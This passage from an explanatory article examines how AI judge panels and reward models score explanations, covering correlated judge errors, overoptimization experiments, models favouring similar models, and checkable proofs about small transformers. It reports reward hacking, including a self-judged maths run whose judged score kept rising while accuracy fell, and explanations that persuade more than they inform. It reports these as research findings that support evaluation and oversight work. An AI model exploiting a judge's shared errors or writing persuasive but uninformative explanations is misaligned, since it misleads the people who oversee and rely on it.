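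Close agreement can even be a bad sign. For five judges with s² = 1, the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's mean is 0.8 × (1 − r), provided no judge is consistently stricter than the others. With independent errors (r = 0), this disagreement is 0.80 and the mean has error variance 0.20. At r = 0.95, disagreement falls to 0.04 and the error variance rises to 0.96. The two add up to 1, so among panels of five equally accurate judges, the one that agrees most has the least accurate mean.

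Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error the judges share. Suppose all five judges give one explanation three points more than another. The scores would be the same whether the first is three points better or the two are equally good and every judge overrates the first one's technical vocabulary by three points.

To measure r, developers therefore need a reference from outside the panel. Using a single stronger judge distorts the estimate, because subtracting its score adds its mistakes to every other judge's apparent error. If the true r is 0.6 and the reference has independent errors with variance 0.5, the estimated correlation is (0.6 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.73. In theory, two references with independent errors would correct this. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two reference judges from different model families, their scores had a rank correlation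 of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two judges did not agree on which answers were better.

### Experiments with several reward models

In encouraging experiments from 2023, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model in place of people. In the more realistic condition, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. They compared the plain average of the five scores with two cautious alternatives, the lowest score and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With up to 12,500 candidates to choose from, the cautious scores led to no overoptimization, but the plain average led to some when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores also needed a drift penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough, compared with 0.2 for a single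 judge. Because the experiments didn't use human ratings, they can't show what happens when the whole panel misjudges what people want.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues looked directly for errors that judges share. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models to serve as judges. The 25 judges were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Panels of judges with different pretraining were harder to exploit than panels whose judges differed only in later training. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less compute, in which the judges share most of one network and presumably more errors too.

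Even the diverse panels had weaknesses that their members shared. Models tuned for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, models tuned for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. A panel of simplicity judges would be especially likely to reward text that is too short. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models disagreed more after a system had been optimized against one of them, so disagreement is a useful warning when only one judge is optimized against. But optimizing against the panel's average favours text that every member overrates, which causes no disagreement.

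Newer results are consistent with this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof that averaging reward models reduces exploitation, but the guarantee depends on how close the average is to the true reward, and averaging does not remove an error that the models share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on grade-school maths using the average verdict of four language models as the reward. Three of the four were frozen, and the fourth was the model being trained. Accuracy rose at first, but in long runs it fell while the average verdict kept improving.

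Afrin and Shihab measured a small benefit from averaging reward models on similar problems. They used five reward models to choose among 32 solutions per problem from a very weak generator. About 37% of the 120 test problems had a correct solution among the 32. Choosing by the average of all five scores picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using the reward models individually. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not reliably better than the average.

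### How similar the judges' errors are

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more pairs of language models agree than their accuracy would produce by chance. The measure is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), where 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2/3), so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer 80% of the time, the measure is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

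Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge). One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). Using a different model to judge an explanation is therefore not enough if it makes similar mistakes to the model that wrote it.

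Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. Both results are correlational, and Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, so neither result shows how similar judges' errors are when the judges rate explanations.

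*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula above, averaging nine such judges reduces the error variance to 0.46 of a single judge's, about as much as averaging 2.2 independent judges would. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

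On the 319 sentence pairs where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Using models from different families hardly helped, and the three most similar pairs of models were all from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings. But on sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between four and six by the same measure.

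A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single judge. On two of Kohli's three data sets, the best single model clearly beat the panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same with 15 models. The majority vote answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly and the best model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. However, developers need reliable labels to find the best judge, and those who score explanations for clarity seldom have them.

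### Automated scores and human ratings of clarity

Schuff and colleagues review earlier comparisons of automated scores with human ratings of explanations. In one by Clinciu and colleagues (2021), people rated the clarity and informativeness of written explanations of Bayesian networks, a type of probability model. The best of 11 automated scores had an average rank correlation of 0.39 with the human ratings, while the clarity and informativeness ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. In another comparison, of explanations for answers about pictures, the best of ten scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the human ratings.

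These scores mainly compare a text with a reference, so a current language model with a good prompt might agree better with people. In *Explingo*, GPT-4o had 96% agreement with human labels, but the labels were for accuracy and completeness, not clarity. The correlations also come from fixed collections of explanations, not from explanations found by searching for the best scores.

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with human ratings overall even if the judge can't tell which explanations of a given model people will prefer. Suppose human ratings and the judge's scores each have variance 5. Differences between the models being explained contribute 4, and people and the judge agree perfectly on these. Differences between explanations of the same model contribute 1, and here their ratings are unrelated. The overall correlation is 0.8, yet picking the highest-scoring of 100 explanations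 of one model is no better than picking at random. According to Afrin and Shihab, a 2026 study by Landesberg found this problem in a benchmark with four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Researchers who validate a clarity judge should therefore report how well it agrees with people on explanations of the same model, before and after optimization.

People's ratings can also mislead. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which users found one decision aid more helpful and trustworthy but performed better with another. They also cite a study in which easy-to-read scientific arguments convinced lay readers more than difficult ones and led them to underestimate the limits of their own knowledge. Simply worded explanations of a model might have the same effect.

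### A human test of optimized explanations

A test of performance would avoid this problem. For each of 20 models, researchers could compare an explanation from before optimization against the judge with one from after. Both should have the same fidelity (the share of the model's decisions they reproduce), since otherwise the optimized version might do better just because it is more accurate. Each participant would see one version per model, assigned at random, and a control group would see no explanation.

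Participants would first predict the model's output for new cases, including cases where a simplified explanation is likely to be wrong, such as young applicants from certain postcodes. They would then look for planted errors, such as a reversed sign or a missing condition, using some of the model's real outputs for comparison. Both versions would contain the same errors, and some explanations would contain none, so that participants gain no advantage by rejecting everything. The researchers would record time and confidence for every answer.

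| Result with the optimized version | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| More correct predictions and more errors found, in no more time | Optimization helped readers |
| No more correct predictions or errors found, but higher confidence | The explanation became more persuasive, not more useful |
| Equal accuracy, but longer times | The judge overlooked something that costs readers effort |
| People predict no better than the control group, but a language model does | The explanation contains information that people can't use |

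Such a study is affordable but too slow to run after every change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 70% correct predictions at the 5% significance level, it needs about 1,370 answers per version. If each person gives 20 answers, that means about 70 people per version, or about 130 if answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. Testing explanations from several stages of optimization would cost more but would also show when to stop optimizing.

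The test would still miss a false explanation that lets people predict the model's answers well. If the model that copied from an answer key always had the key in its prompt, people could predict every answer correctly from an explanation that never mentioned the key. The result would also apply only to readers like the participants.

### Proofs that a program can check

For some explanations, a program can check a mathematical claim about the model instead of estimating the explanation's quality. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right on 99.92% of all inputs on average. The researchers found from the weights that a model gives about 3.4 times as much attention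 to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to.

They then used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that computes a bound from the model's weights and a theorem that, for any weights, this bound is no higher than the true accuracy. The explanation lets the program skip cases, and the program assumes the worst about anything left unexplained, so a poor explanation can lower the bound but can't make it false. For example, if the explained part of the model puts the correct answer five points ahead of the next-highest answer, and the rest of the model could reduce this lead by at most three, the program counts the input as correct. If the rest could reduce the lead by six, the program counts the input as wrong, even if the model gets it right.

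The length of a proof is the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound. The table gives estimates rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Method | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its parts and check fewer cases | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
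| The same, without one technique for tightening the bound | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

A developer could reward high bounds and short proofs together, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as optimizing accuracy and simplicity directly. As long as the theorem and the program contain no mistakes, a false bound can't pass, so rewarding short proofs does not encourage false bounds. The bound also depends on the model's weights, which a judge of text is not given. Among one group of proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention pattern was closer to the simplified description.

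Favoring brevity can still make a bound too loose. The shortest true bound, that accuracy is at least zero, needs no computation and holds for every model. Running the model on every input gives the tightest bound but uses no explanation. The developer must therefore decide how much tightness to give up for brevity, just as they must choose the weight on fidelity.

The method may not extend to large models. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst possible combined error was so large that the bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't accumulate in practice. Their models had a single layer, and they could try every case only for inputs of up to four numbers.

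A proof that counts as short can also be hard to read, because it can still involve two million operations. People would instead read the sentence about attending to larger numbers and copying them, but the program checks only the bound, not the sentence. The sentence leaves out that copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, up to about 6.
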